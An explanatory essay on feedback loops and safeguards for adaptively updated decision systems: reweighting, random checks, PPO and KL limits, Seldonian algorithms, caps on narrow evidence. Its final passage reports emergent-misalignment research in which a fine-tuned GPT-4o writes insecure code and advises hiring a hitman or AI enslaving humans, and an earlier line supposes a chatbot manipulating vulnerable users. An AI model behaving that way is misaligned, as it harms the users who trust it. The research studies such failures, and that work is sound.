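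A stable point can be a bad one. At 5% the office's predictions are exactly right, but the longer form causes one error in five. If the program predicted zero risk for everyone, nobody would get the longer form and the error rate would be 4%. The program's average squared error would also fall, from 0.0475 to 0.040. Retraining would never lead to this solution, because on any given set of data, predicting zero fits worse than predicting the observed rate.

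Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models lie close together when people react weakly and the loss is well behaved. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that this guarantee can be uninformative. In its example, the model is a single number θ and the data always equal εθ. With the paper's constants β and γ set to 1, the loss is θ²/2 − θ × data. If ε is 0.8, retraining takes θ from 1 to 0.8, then to 0.64, and eventually to 0. The first retraining lowers the loss on the existing data from −0.30 to −0.32, but the loss rises to −0.19 once the new model is in use and the data shift. The process ends at a loss of 0, the worst possible result, even though every retraining lowers the loss on the data available at the time.

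Miller and colleagues recommend estimating how people react to a model and choosing the model with those reactions in mind. This is more demanding because it requires trying different models on real people. Success is also harder to confirm. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a model's own data are enough to show that it is stable, but showing that it is optimal means comparing it with every alternative. The basic theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which ignores what people learn from earlier versions.

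A predictive system's accuracy after release is a poor guide to whether it helps. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses a survival model to reserve palliative radiotherapy for the cancer patients expected to live longest. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they lose the treatment. But those tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients now die sooner, and the model separates short survivors from long survivors better than before. Conversely, some US school districts predict which pupils may not graduate so that they can help them, and successful help makes the predictions wrong. A system that learned from those pupils' graduations without a record of the help might learn to predict that similar pupils will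 graduate without it.

### Five kinds of loop

Not every feedback loop makes things worse. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts loops by the part of the process that a decision affects and illustrates each kind with a simulated website that recommends an item to two groups of users.

| Loop | What a decision changes | Possible example at the benefits office | Result on the simulated website |
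|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who takes part | People stop claiming after repeated checks | One group fell from 504 to 89 of 1,000 users |
| Individual | The people themselves | A check teaches a claimant to avoid mistakes | The two groups' interests moved further apart |
| Feature | The information about a person | Each check adds to a claimant's record of past checks | An initial bias against one group disappeared |
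| Model | Which outcomes enter the training data | Only checked claims supply outcomes | Predictions improved quickly for one group and slowly for the other |
| Outcome | The result | Longer forms cause errors | Predictions settled about 0.2 away from users' real interest, on a scale from 0 to 1 |

In the feature loop, the website initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2. Each recommendation then produced new, accurate information about what the user liked, and the bias almost disappeared. Pagan and colleagues built that accuracy into the simulation, so the result doesn't show how often real loops correct themselves. It does suggest checking whether a wrong decision produces evidence of the error. The benefits office gets such evidence when it scores someone too high, but not when it scores someone too low.

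A loop cannot correct itself if the new evidence contains the same mistake. In *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning*, Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues (2026) simulated teaching software that estimates each pupil's ability and sets exercises at that level. Pupils learn fastest when the exercises match their ability. All 10,000 simulated pupils came from the same range of abilities, but for a fifth of them the software marked 5% of correct answers wrong, as it might if it mistook imperfect English for poor understanding.

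After 100 exercises, those pupils had reached an average ability of 0.884 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.922 for the others. Both groups had started at about 0.5, so the affected pupils made 9% less progress. The software underestimated everyone because its estimates lagged behind their learning, but it underestimated the affected pupils more, rating them at 0.593.

In the simulation, the gap persisted because the marking errors continued, not because the software failed to revise an early misjudgement. Starting every estimate 0.2 too high or too low barely changed the gap, because the starting value had little effect on the estimates after a few dozen exercises.

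Giving pupils exercises of random difficulty 10% of the time reduced the gap only from 0.038 to 0.035, because the same faulty marking applied to the random exercises. A targeted retest reduced it to 0.003. When the software had rated a pupil well below the rest of the cohort for five exercises in a row, it set a slightly harder one and, if the pupil passed, raised its estimate to that level. This method suits software that wrongly rejects correct answers but doesn't accept wrong ones. If it also accepted wrong answers, some pupils would receive exercises that were too hard.

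The 5% figure comes from a small test of three language models. One rejected two of 40 correct answers written in second-language English, and the other two rejected none. The gap in learning also depended on how the software estimated ability. When a neural network replaced the simple method, a 5% rate of marking errors no longer reduced learning, though the software still underrated the affected pupils.

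### Reweighting and random checks

To correct for selective feedback, the office first has to record how likely the system was to select each claim. It has to do this at the time of selection, because the system's scoring weights change overnight. It should also mark the claims that staff add by hand, which have no known probability of selection.

With that record, the office can weight each checked claim by 1 divided by its probability of selection (Horvitz–Thompson weighting). Suppose North and South each have 5,000 claims, and the office has drifted to checking 452 in North and 48 in South. Each checked claim then represents about 11 claims in North and 104 in South. Weighting turns the 22.6 errors found in North into 250 and the 1.9 found in South into 200, which are the true totals. Unlike discarding records, this method keeps all the data, but one extra error found in South would raise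 that district's estimate by about half.

Weighting cannot help with claims that had no chance of selection, and the real office checks only the 500 highest-scoring claims, so it needs some random checks. Suppose it keeps the top 450 and draws the other 50 at random from the remaining 9,550 claims. Errors turn up in 20% of the 500 overall, so if the scores rank claims sensibly, checking the 50 lowest-scoring of them would have found at most about ten errors. The random checks that replace them find one or two. At worst, the weekly total of errors found falls from 100 to about 92.

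In return, the office gets evidence about claims that the program would have ignored, including those it scores too low. One week of checks provides little evidence, though, because each random check represents 191 claims, and in about one week in five the 50 checks find no errors. After a year, the office could use the 2,600 random checks to estimate the weekly number of errors outside the top 450 claims to within about 65 either way. The true number is about 310. The office could also use the same checks to detect an increase in errors.

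Random checks also burden claimants. About 48 of the 50 random checks each week would fall on people whose claims are correct, compared with at least 40 of the checks they replace. Critics of random tax audits make the same objection, and Henderson and colleagues describe pressure on the US tax agency to do fewer. The agency selects about 15,000 returns a year at random, within groups based on income and tax credits, and audits them almost line by line. It uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train one of its main risk scores. It excludes the results of its targeted audits from that training, which largely breaks the feedback loop but also means that most of its audits do not help improve the score.

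Henderson and colleagues tested a method that makes selection more likely for riskier tax returns without ruling out the others. The program sorts returns into bins by predicted risk, chooses a bin with a probability that rises with its average risk, and then picks a return from it at random. One setting adjusts the method from nearly uniform selection to a strong preference for high risk. Because every return's chance of selection is known, the program can produce an unbiased estimate for all taxpayers. In tests on past audits, the method brought in about as much revenue as the alternatives, but its estimates varied more.

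Random checks do not fix faulty measurement, as the teaching simulation showed. They also do not separate a claimant's own mistakes from those caused by a longer form. To separate them, the office would have to vary the form at random.

Reweighting can also cause excessive and narrow updates. In the earlier scoring example, one error raised the weight on "recent change of address" by 0.035. If the claim had come from a random check and the program had multiplied the change by 191, the weight would have risen by 6.7, multiplying the estimated odds of an error by about 800 for everyone who had recently moved. Capping the multiplier prevents this but brings back some of the bias. The office could instead collect random checks for several months and use them first to correct the overall level of risk. Ma and colleagues found that changing this single number was safer than refitting every weight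 on a few hundred records.

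## Limiting the size of updates

A cap on the multiplier for random checks removes one cause of excessive updates, but a data-entry fault or a postal strike could still change the decision rule far too much overnight. An update limit is a fixed bound on how much the decision rule can change, in one update or in total, whatever the cause.

### Where to set the limit

The benefits office could set a limit at any of five points between the night's outcomes and the next morning's checks.

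| What the limit applies to | Possible limit at the benefits office | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | Each update closes 5% of the gap | A huge gap still causes a large change |
| Gradient | The night's outcomes can push the weights by at most a set amount | Pushes in the same direction add up over many nights |
| Weights | No weight changes by more than 2% a night | A small change in a weight can have a large effect |
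| Predicted risks | The average prediction shifts only slightly | Small shifts near the cutoff change many decisions |
| Decisions | At most 25 of the 500 selected claims differ | Scores can change a great deal before any decision does |

A gradient is the list of changes that the outcomes call for, one per weight, before the program multiplies them by the step size. Gradient clipping scales the list down whenever its length (the square root of the sum of the squares) exceeds a maximum, c:

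clipped gradient = gradient × c / length

In the earlier reweighting example, one random check produced a change of about 134 in a weight, which the step size of 0.05 reduced to 6.7. With c set to 2, that weight could rise by at most 0.1, which raises the odds by about 11%. But clipping scales the whole gradient, so it would also cut the influence of the night's other 99 checks to about a 67th, a problem that capping each case separately avoids.

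Limits on the weights are easy to apply but hard to interpret. Suppose the program records monthly income in pounds and an update changes the weight on it by 0.001. The odds for someone who earns £2,000 change by a factor of 7.4 relative to someone who earns nothing. If the program recorded income in thousands of pounds, the same update would change the weight by 1. A limit of 0.01 would allow the update in the first program and block it in the second, although the two make identical predictions. *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics* (Tran, 2026) makes the same point about gradients, whose size can change with the units while the predictions stay the same.

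Limits on predictions avoid this problem, but they don't directly limit changes in decisions. If the office checked every claim above a 30% risk, moving a claim from 29.9% to 30.1% would trigger a check, while a claim that moved from 50% to 90% would be checked either way. The simplest way to measure the effect on decisions is to score last week's 10,000 claims with the algorithm before and after the update and count how many of the 500 selected claims differ.

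### Trust regions and PPO

Reinforcement learning has the most developed methods for limiting changes in behaviour. Its decision rule is a policy, written π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action a in situation s. The usual measure of the distance between two policies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π_old ‖ π_new) = sum over all actions a of π_old(a|s) × log(π_old(a|s) / π_new(a|s))

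The divergence is zero when the policies agree, and it grows without limit as the new policy's probability of taking an action the old policy took approaches zero. For example, a coding assistant might respond to one kind of request with a question half the time and an edit half the time. If an update changes this to 60% questions and 40% edits, the divergence is about 0.02. If the update changes it to 99% questions and 1% edits, the divergence is about 1.6.

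Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) looks for the best new policy within a set distance of the old one. As Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, the method solves:

maximize the average of r × A, subject to average KL(π_old ‖ π_new) ≤ δ

- r is the probability ratio π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s), which shows how much more likely the new policy is to take the recorded action.
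- A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better that action turned out than the old policy's average in the same situation.
- δ is the update limit.

The limit is necessary because the records come from the old policy. They are a good guide to a policy that behaves almost the same way, but a very different policy would encounter situations that the records don't cover. The theory behind TRPO, which Wang, He and colleagues (2019) restate in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, makes this precise:

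true performance of π_new ≥ estimated performance − C × largest KL in any situation

C is the largest possible absolute advantage times 4γ/(1 − γ)², where γ sets how much future rewards count. When γ is 0.99, a common value, the multiplier is 39,600, so the guarantee is useful only for tiny changes. In practice, engineers choose a much looser δ and apply it to the average divergence, which gives up the guarantee. An average can also hide a large change in a few situations. If the assistant changed its probabilities from 50–50 to 99–1 in 2% of situations and changed nothing else, the average divergence would be only about 0.03. A chatbot that learned to manipulate the most vulnerable 2% of its users could therefore stay within such a limit.

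A KL penalty replaces the fixed limit with a price:

maximize the average of r × A − β × KL(π_old ‖ π_new)

Here β is the penalty for each unit of divergence. A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty at any fixed β, and a value that works well for one problem may work poorly for another. Schulman and colleagues therefore tested a version that adjusts β automatically, doubling it when an update's divergence is more than 1.5 times the target and halving it when the divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5.

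Their main proposal, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits the reward for moving. Solving TRPO's constrained problem at each update is slow for large models, as *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) notes, and PPO approximates it with a simpler calculation:

maximize the average of min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end of that range. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the old policy took an action 10% of the time. If the action turned out well, raising its probability increases the formula's value only until the probability reaches 12%. If the action turned out badly, lowering its probability stops increasing the value at 8%. The minimum matters when a probability has moved the wrong way. If a bad action has become 50% more likely, the formula uses the full ratio of 1.5, so reversing the change still increases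 the value.

Schulman and colleagues compared these methods on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping averaged 0.82 with ε at 0.2, 0.76 with a tighter limit of 0.1 and 0.70 with a looser limit of 0.3. The best adaptive penalty averaged 0.74 and the best fixed penalty 0.72. With no limit, the average was −0.39, mainly because the trained policy scored far below the random one on one task. The networks were small and the tasks needed little compute, but the results show that unlimited updates can be worse than no learning.

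Clipping does not strictly bound the change in policy. Wang and colleagues found ratios above 4 on almost all their tasks, although ε was 0.2, which gives a nominal maximum of 1.2. Once an action's ratio leaves the range, that action stops pushing the policy further, but all actions share the same weights, so updates driven by other actions can still push its ratio outwards. Momentum that the optimizer carries over from earlier steps can do the same. The conditions for this occurred in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task.

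Even a ratio within the range doesn't guarantee a small change in the policy, because it covers only the action that the old policy took. Suppose the old policy chose among three actions with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the recorded action is the first. A new policy with probabilities of 50%, 0% and 50% has a ratio of 1 for that action, yet the KL divergence is infinite. Wang and colleagues changed the method so that KL divergence triggers the limit and the policy is pushed back once it moves too far, which improved both performance and learning speed. Anyone who relies on PPO as a safety limit should measure the divergence after each update and discard the update if it is too large.

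### Limits on harm

A limit on distance treats good and bad changes alike. Other methods allow any change that is unlikely to do harm.

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, consider a company that wants to try new web pages but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue. Their rule applies at every point in time:

total reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × total reward the default would have earned

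The default is the established choice, and α is the share of its results that the company can tolerate losing. If α is 10% and the benefits office's present rule finds 20 errors a day, the office must average at least 18. Each day under the present rule therefore adds two errors to a surplus that can offset later shortfalls. If a new rule might find as few as 10, a one-day trial could fall eight short of the required 18, so the office first needs four days under the present rule. As results come in, the office can revise its worst plausible figure for the new rule. Once that figure reaches 18, the office can use the new rule every day.

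In a simulation with α at 10%, this method eventually did almost as well as an unrestricted bandit. Wu and colleagues also prove that some loss is unavoidable, and in the worst case the extra loss doubles when α is halved. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) reduces the loss with simple changes to the test and to the choice of action. But the limit applies only to the running total. After 50 weeks under the present rule, it would allow the office to find no errors at all for five weeks. An office that couldn't accept even one such week would need a weekly limit as well.

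Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, require evidence before any change:

1. The user chooses a minimum performance, such as that of the present policy, and an acceptable chance δ of falling below it, such as 5%.
2. The program uses a fifth of the records to find one promising candidate.
3. It uses the rest to calculate a lower bound on the candidate's performance, reweighting each record by how likely the candidate was to make the same decisions.
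4. It adopts the candidate if the lower bound reaches the minimum. Otherwise it reports "no solution found" and keeps the present policy.

The program needs separate records for the test because a search over many policies will find some that look good by chance. Testing even two candidates on the same records could double the risk of a false pass.

On a standard test problem, in which a simulated car must rock back and forth to escape a valley, the most cautious version found an improvement with 900 recorded runs. A version that relied on an approximate statistical method needed as few as 50. Wrong approvals stayed below 0.6%, compared with the 5% allowed. The guarantee assumes that the future resembles the past, but people often choose an adaptive system because conditions change. The guarantee also fails if claimants react to the new policy in ways that can't be seen in the old records.

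Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extend this approach from poor performance to any harm that a user can measure. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Each algorithm must satisfy:

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the data, a is the learning algorithm, and a(D) is the decision rule it produces. The function g measures harm and is positive when the harm is unacceptable, and δ is the highest acceptable chance that g(a(D)) is positive. The designer writes the goal in this form, gives users a way to define g without knowing statistics, and then builds an algorithm that meets the condition. The algorithm picks a candidate rule using part of the data and tests it on the rest, as in the 2015 method. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "no solution found".

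One experiment compared two algorithms for adjusting insulin doses in simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, who inject insulin before meals. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can be fatal. Both algorithms learned from the results of an initial dosing policy. The standard algorithm's reward included a penalty for low blood sugar, but it still often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common. A policy could score well despite causing more low blood sugar if it improved control overall, or the algorithm's estimate of the risk could be wrong because data were limited. The Seldonian algorithm could change the policy only when the data gave enough confidence that low blood sugar would not increase. In 200 trials, it never proposed a policy that made low blood sugar more common, and it found safe improvements with between one and five months of data.

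These guarantees depend on correct proofs. One family of methods allows larger departures from the present policy where there is more data, which sensibly combines limits on distance and harm. Its designers said the methods were provably safe, and two later papers repeated the claim. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) showed that they were not provably safe, although they had done well in experiments.

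### Limits per update and in total

PPO replaces the old policy with the new one after each round, so its limit applies only to the change from the most recent version. Small permitted changes can therefore add up to a very large one.

Suppose the benefits office lets each weight grow by at most 2% a night. Over a quarter with 65 updates, a weight can grow by a factor of 1.02⁶⁵, or about 3.6. If the weight on "recent change of address" starts at 0.5, it initially multiplies the odds of an error by 1.6. By the end of the quarter, it could multiply them by 6.1, even if every update stays within the limit.

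Changes made under a KL limit can accumulate even faster. If the coding assistant starts at 50% questions and each update reaches a divergence limit of 0.02, seven updates in the same direction take it to about 99%. Its divergence from the starting policy is then about 1.5, roughly 75 times the limit for one update.

The solution is a second limit, measured from the reference version, which is the last version that people approved. If no weight may move more than 25% from its value in that version, a weight growing at 2% a night reaches the limit on the 12th night and stays there until someone approves a new reference version. The limits can therefore also help people decide when to schedule a review.

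The two limits also slow large changes that are justified. At 2% a night, a weight needs 35 nightly updates to double, which take seven weeks. With the 25% limit as well, the doubling needs four human approvals, three to let the weight keep growing and a fourth to make the doubled weight part of the reference version. If the doubled weight would help find 20 more errors a week, at most 140 errors would be missed over the seven weeks, plus any missed while waiting for approval.

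A weight of zero can never change under a percentage limit, so the office needs a small fixed allowance for weights near zero. Several permitted changes can also add up to a large one. If a claim has eight features with a weight of 0.5 each and all eight weights rise by 25%, the odds for that claim rise 2.7-fold. The office should therefore apply the total limit to decisions too, for instance by requiring that at least 400 of the 500 selected claims are ones the reference version would also select from the same set.

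Guarantees against harm also weaken as updates accumulate. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* originally stated that the chance of at least one bad policy over k updates was at most 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ, or 1 if that is smaller. At 5% per update, the bound reaches 100% after 20 updates, which is four weeks at the benefits office, and there is no longer any guarantee. To keep the total risk at 5% over a quarter, the office would have to allow less than 0.08% per update, and it would need much more data to approve any update.

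A moving standard of comparison makes this worse. The self-driving method in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) adopts a candidate if the lower bound on its performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. The adopted candidate becomes the standard for the next comparison, so performance should rise with every change. But if a worse policy passes by chance, later candidates only have to beat that one. Also comparing each candidate with the reference version would prevent a series of such mistakes from lowering the standard.

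### Distance from the original model

There is evidence that a language model's distance from its original version also predicts how much it forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce fixed example answers. The two methods could reach similar performance on the new task, but supervised fine-tuning weakened earlier abilities, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged.

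The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task. In a small image-recognition experiment, it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. For the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%. This is useful because nobody can list everything a large model could do before an update, but a developer can measure divergence on the new task during training.

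The training method affected forgetting mainly through how far it moved the model from the original. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, so it tends to settle on a solution close to the model's existing behavior. In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would require the smallest change from the original model. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

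Whether reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning depends on the conditions. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds that supervised fine-tuning can forget less in a simplified model that starts with only one typical kind of answer. When the model starts with several kinds, which is closer to a real language model, reinforcement learning forgets less. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) studies a simple model with one old and one new behaviour, in which supervised training on new data alone removes the old behaviour completely. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can preserve the old behaviour, but may fail if it becomes so rare that small batches don't include it. If 1% of a model's answers show the old behaviour, a batch of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. Adding some old examples to the batches solves this.

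Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger divergence on a new task damages old abilities, and they did not test the largest models. Their results support limiting total KL divergence but don't establish a safe limit, so a developer still has to test the old abilities that matter most.

### When the starting point is bad

A drawback of these limits is that they protect whatever rule the system starts with. If the benefits office's reference version scores seasonal workers far too low, a 25% limit keeps later versions close to that mistake. Limits on harm can have the same effect, since a rule that is "no worse than the default" may still be bad. In *Conservative Bandits*, the limit also tends to reduce performance more when the default is further from the best choice, which is when the company most needs to change.

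Also, if the benefits office makes no random checks, reweighting will underestimate any rule that chooses claims the present rule ignores. The program could then report "no solution found" every night, however bad the present rule is.

The objection is strongest against a limit on distance that applies to every change, and weaker if the limit covers only automatic updates and people can replace the whole rule after testing a new one. Strong evidence can also justify a large automatic change. In the simulated car problem, all three versions of the 2015 method moved directly to an optimal policy with 5,000 recorded runs. The office could allow small updates automatically, require a high-confidence test for larger ones, and leave anything beyond the total limit to its staff.

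The system should not be able to relax its own limits to escape a bad starting point. In Tran's design, a failed check leaves the approved version in place, and only an authorized person can change a limit on harm. The office can make that person's decision easier by recording how large each update would have been without the limit. If updates to the weight for seasonal workers reach the limit every night, and random checks confirm that these workers' claims contain more errors than predicted, the office has good reason to approve a large correction at once.

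Some limits should also apply to the starting point. A Seldonian constraint can set an absolute standard, such as a maximum difference in prediction error between men and women, instead of requiring only that the new rule be no worse than the old one. If no candidate meets that standard, the algorithm returns "no solution found", but the present rule may not meet it either. The office should run the same test on the reference version and stop using that version if it fails.

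## Limiting updates that are too narrowly focused

An update can meet every size limit and still be based on only five claims, one district or a few persistent users. The right safeguard depends on whether the evidence covers too few cases, places or people.

| What is too narrow | How it shows in the data | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | The result changes if one or two cases drop out | A minimum number of cases for every option compared |
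| Group | One group supplies far more of the evidence than its share of the decisions | A separate test for each group |
| Source | A few accounts or teams supply most of the feedback | A cap on each source's influence |
| Measure | The measure used in training improves while others stay flat or fall | Several required measures, each with its own minimum |

### Too few cases

A rule that adjusts after every outcome can quickly leave too few cases to compare, as a medical trial shows. *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) describes a trial in newborns whose lungs were failing. Conventional treatment relied on ventilators and drugs. In extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body so that the lungs can rest. The doctors estimated that at least 80% of the infants would die under conventional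 treatment, and they expected ECMO to save most of them. They didn't want to withhold it from half of the infants, so they used a "play-the-winner" rule, in which each result changed the odds of the next infant receiving each treatment.

The rule works like an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. For each infant, the statisticians draw a ball, assign the treatment it represents and put the ball back. They then add a ball for the same treatment if the infant survives, or for the other treatment if the infant dies.

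The first infant drew ECMO and survived, which made the odds 2 to 1 in favour of ECMO. The second drew conventional treatment and died, which made them 3 to 1. The next eight all drew ECMO and survived. The draws then ended because the team had decided to stop after adding ten balls of one kind. Two more infants received ECMO without a draw, and both survived. In total, all 11 infants on ECMO survived, and the one on conventional treatment died. Only ten of the 12 infants were randomized, although some later accounts say all 12 were.

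Such a lopsided result was quite likely from the start. Even if ECMO always worked and conventional treatment always failed, there was a 36% chance that the rule would give conventional treatment to at most one of ten infants. Bartlett and colleagues later wrote that they should have started with two or three pairs of balls. Three pairs would have cut the 36% chance to 13%.

They still concluded that the study "proves that ECMO improves survival", relying heavily on evidence from outside the draws. Before ECMO was available, more than 90% of similar infants at their hospital had died. In the months after the trial, eight more infants received ECMO and survived, and two who did not receive it died.

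Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, writes that he and his colleagues in Boston were not convinced because the one infant on conventional treatment had been the sickest in the trial and the Michigan team had not published the data behind its historical death rate. The statistician Donald Berry replied that the existing evidence was ample and that assigning more infants to conventional treatment was unethical. How convincing the evidence is depends on what one believed beforehand. In a reanalysis, Pawel and Held (2025), in *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization*, put the probability that ECMO was better at 99% if one rules out in advance that the treatments are equally good, and at 86% if one starts with a 50% chance that they are.

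Ware's team ran a second trial, which gave the two treatments equal chances until four infants in one group had died. Four of ten died on conventional treatment and none of nine on ECMO. The team then gave ECMO to 20 more infants, of whom 19 survived. The 40% death rate on conventional treatment was far below the 85% in the team's own past records, which shows the danger of filling a gap in the data with old figures. (Berry thought that the Michigan infants had been sicker.)

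The *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996), a much larger trial, settled the main question. It reports that 30 of 93 infants assigned to ECMO died, compared with 54 of 92 assigned to conventional care. Cochrane's *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infants* combines all four newborn trials and finds that ECMO cut the risk of death by more than half.

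The Michigan rule picked the better treatment but produced too little evidence to persuade doubters. Macrae and Field (2016) write in *Our study 20 years on*, a look back at the British trial, that the poor quality of the two early American trials held back the wider use of ECMO. In *A Conversation with Nancy Flournoy* (2015), the statistician complains that critics attacked the adaptive design when they should have discussed the sample size. *Efficient randomized-adaptive designs* (2009) attributes the problem to the high variability of the play-the-winner rule. Both explanations fit, since that variability left one group with a single infant.

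A minimum sample therefore has to apply to each option. Trials can start with a "burn-in" period of equal allocation, and *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020) describes a later trial of the drug fluoxetine that used the same rule with a burn-in to avoid having too few controls. They can also keep every treatment's chance between 10% and 90%. Pawel and Held propose a smoother method:

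chance of the new treatment = probability that it is better + ½ × probability that the two are equal

If the new treatment has a 20% probability of being better, a 30% probability of being worse and a 50% probability of being equal, the next patient has a 45% chance of receiving it. In simulations, cautious methods like this one usually gave more reliable conclusions but put fewer patients on the better treatment.

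The benefits office could require 100 checks of a claim type before changing that type's weight. If about 20% of those claims contain errors, 100 randomly chosen checks would estimate the error rate to within about 8 percentage points, compared with 16 for 25 checks. But a rare type with three checks a week would take about eight months to reach 100, so the office might have to combine it with similar types in the meantime.

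### One group of people

More cases don't help if they all come from the same group. When one district's fraud team supplied every result on housing claims, 1,000 checks would have been no better than 100 as evidence about the other districts. To detect this problem, the office can compare each group's share of the night's evidence with its share of the decisions that the update would affect. Past decisions can cause such gaps by creating a feedback loop that leaves a group with too little data.

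A subgroup test compares the old and new versions separately for each group. Suppose employees make 9,000 of the week's claims and self-employed people make 1,000, and the old version classifies 80% of each group's claims correctly. An update based mostly on employees' claims raises accuracy to 82% for employees but lowers it to 70% for self-employed people. Overall accuracy rises from 80% to 80.8%, although the program now misclassifies 100 more claims from self-employed people.

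If the office tests an update on 20 separate subgroups and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless update will fail at least one test 64% of the time. A stricter standard for each test reduces false alarms but misses more real harm, especially in small groups. The office can avoid part of this problem by applying the update only to the group that supplied the evidence. The fraud team's results would then change scores only in its own district, and other districts' scores would stay the same until those districts had their own results.

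### One source of feedback

Suppose a chatbot's developer collects 1,000 ratings on whether its replies should be shorter. Thirty accounts supply 400 of them, all in favour. Another 600 accounts give one rating each and split evenly. The measured support depends on how many ratings the developer counts from each account, assuming that each of the 30 gave at least five:

- no cap: (400 + 300) / 1,000 = 70%
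- five per account: (150 + 300) / 750 = 60%
- one per account: (30 + 300) / 630 = about 52%

A developer who makes any change with more than 60% support would shorten the replies only if there were no cap. Dividing 1 by the sum of the accounts' squared shares of the ratings gives the effective number of accounts, which measures how concentrated the ratings are. If the 30 accounts each gave the same number of ratings, the effective number is about 169, although 630 accounts took part.

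The strictest cap, one rating per person, isn't always the best because it discards most of the information from someone who rates 13 different replies. A cap of five is a compromise, as is a separate cap for each topic.

A cap on each team's share of the total weight may work better for the benefits office. Suppose one team supplies 70 of the night's 100 results and finds errors in 40% of its claims, while the other teams find errors in 20% of theirs. Without a cap, the combined rate is 34%. Capping the first team at a quarter of the weight lowers the rate to 25%. If only one team has reported results, the office should postpone the update.

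A cap per account can't stop someone who controls many accounts. If the 30 users spread their 400 ratings over 400 accounts, every account would stay within a cap of one rating and support would return to 70%. The developer can make accounts harder to open, give new ones less weight or group those that share a device or a payment card. The developer can also ask a random sample of users for ratings. If the chatbot has 100,000 users, a sample of 100 would include, on average, fewer than one of the 400 accounts. Sampling works only if most of the people asked respond.

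The usual example of coordinated feedback is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and shut down after it posted racist and offensive messages. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" within the first 24 hours. It is much less clear how much Tay learned from these users. PCWorld reported that Lee did not explain how the attack worked, and that many people believed users had told Tay to "repeat after me" and that it then added the phrases to its vocabulary. A program that repeats a phrase on command has not updated anything. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay began by parroting users and later produced offensive remarks of its own. It may have learned to do so, but a chatbot with a fixed rule can also produce such remarks in a hostile conversation.

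Tay is therefore good evidence that groups will organize to abuse a public system, but weak evidence about updates. A cap on each account's influence could have limited what Tay learned, but it would not have reduced the parroting. Microsoft would have had to remove the command or filter the replies to prevent that.

### One measure

An update based on many cases, groups and sources can still improve only one measure. The benefits office might find 20% more overpayments after an update but 30% fewer underpayments. If it gives overpayments two-thirds of the weight when averaging the two changes, the update looks like an improvement. A separate minimum for each measure would block it. The office also needs measures that seem unrelated to the update, because training a language model on one narrow task can change its behaviour elsewhere.

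The clearest example is what researchers call emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) expands on results first published in 2025. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The trained model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code. It told one user who was fed up with her husband to consider hiring a hitman, and it said AI should enslave humans.

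On eight selected questions, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original gave none. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a rate of 6% on a broader set of 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect was nearly absent in weaker models, but the rate reached about 50% in GPT-4.1.

Comparison models trained on secure code did not show this effect, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a security class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the answers as well as their content. A model that gives insecure code to someone who trusts it is behaving like a malicious assistant, and it may generalize from that.

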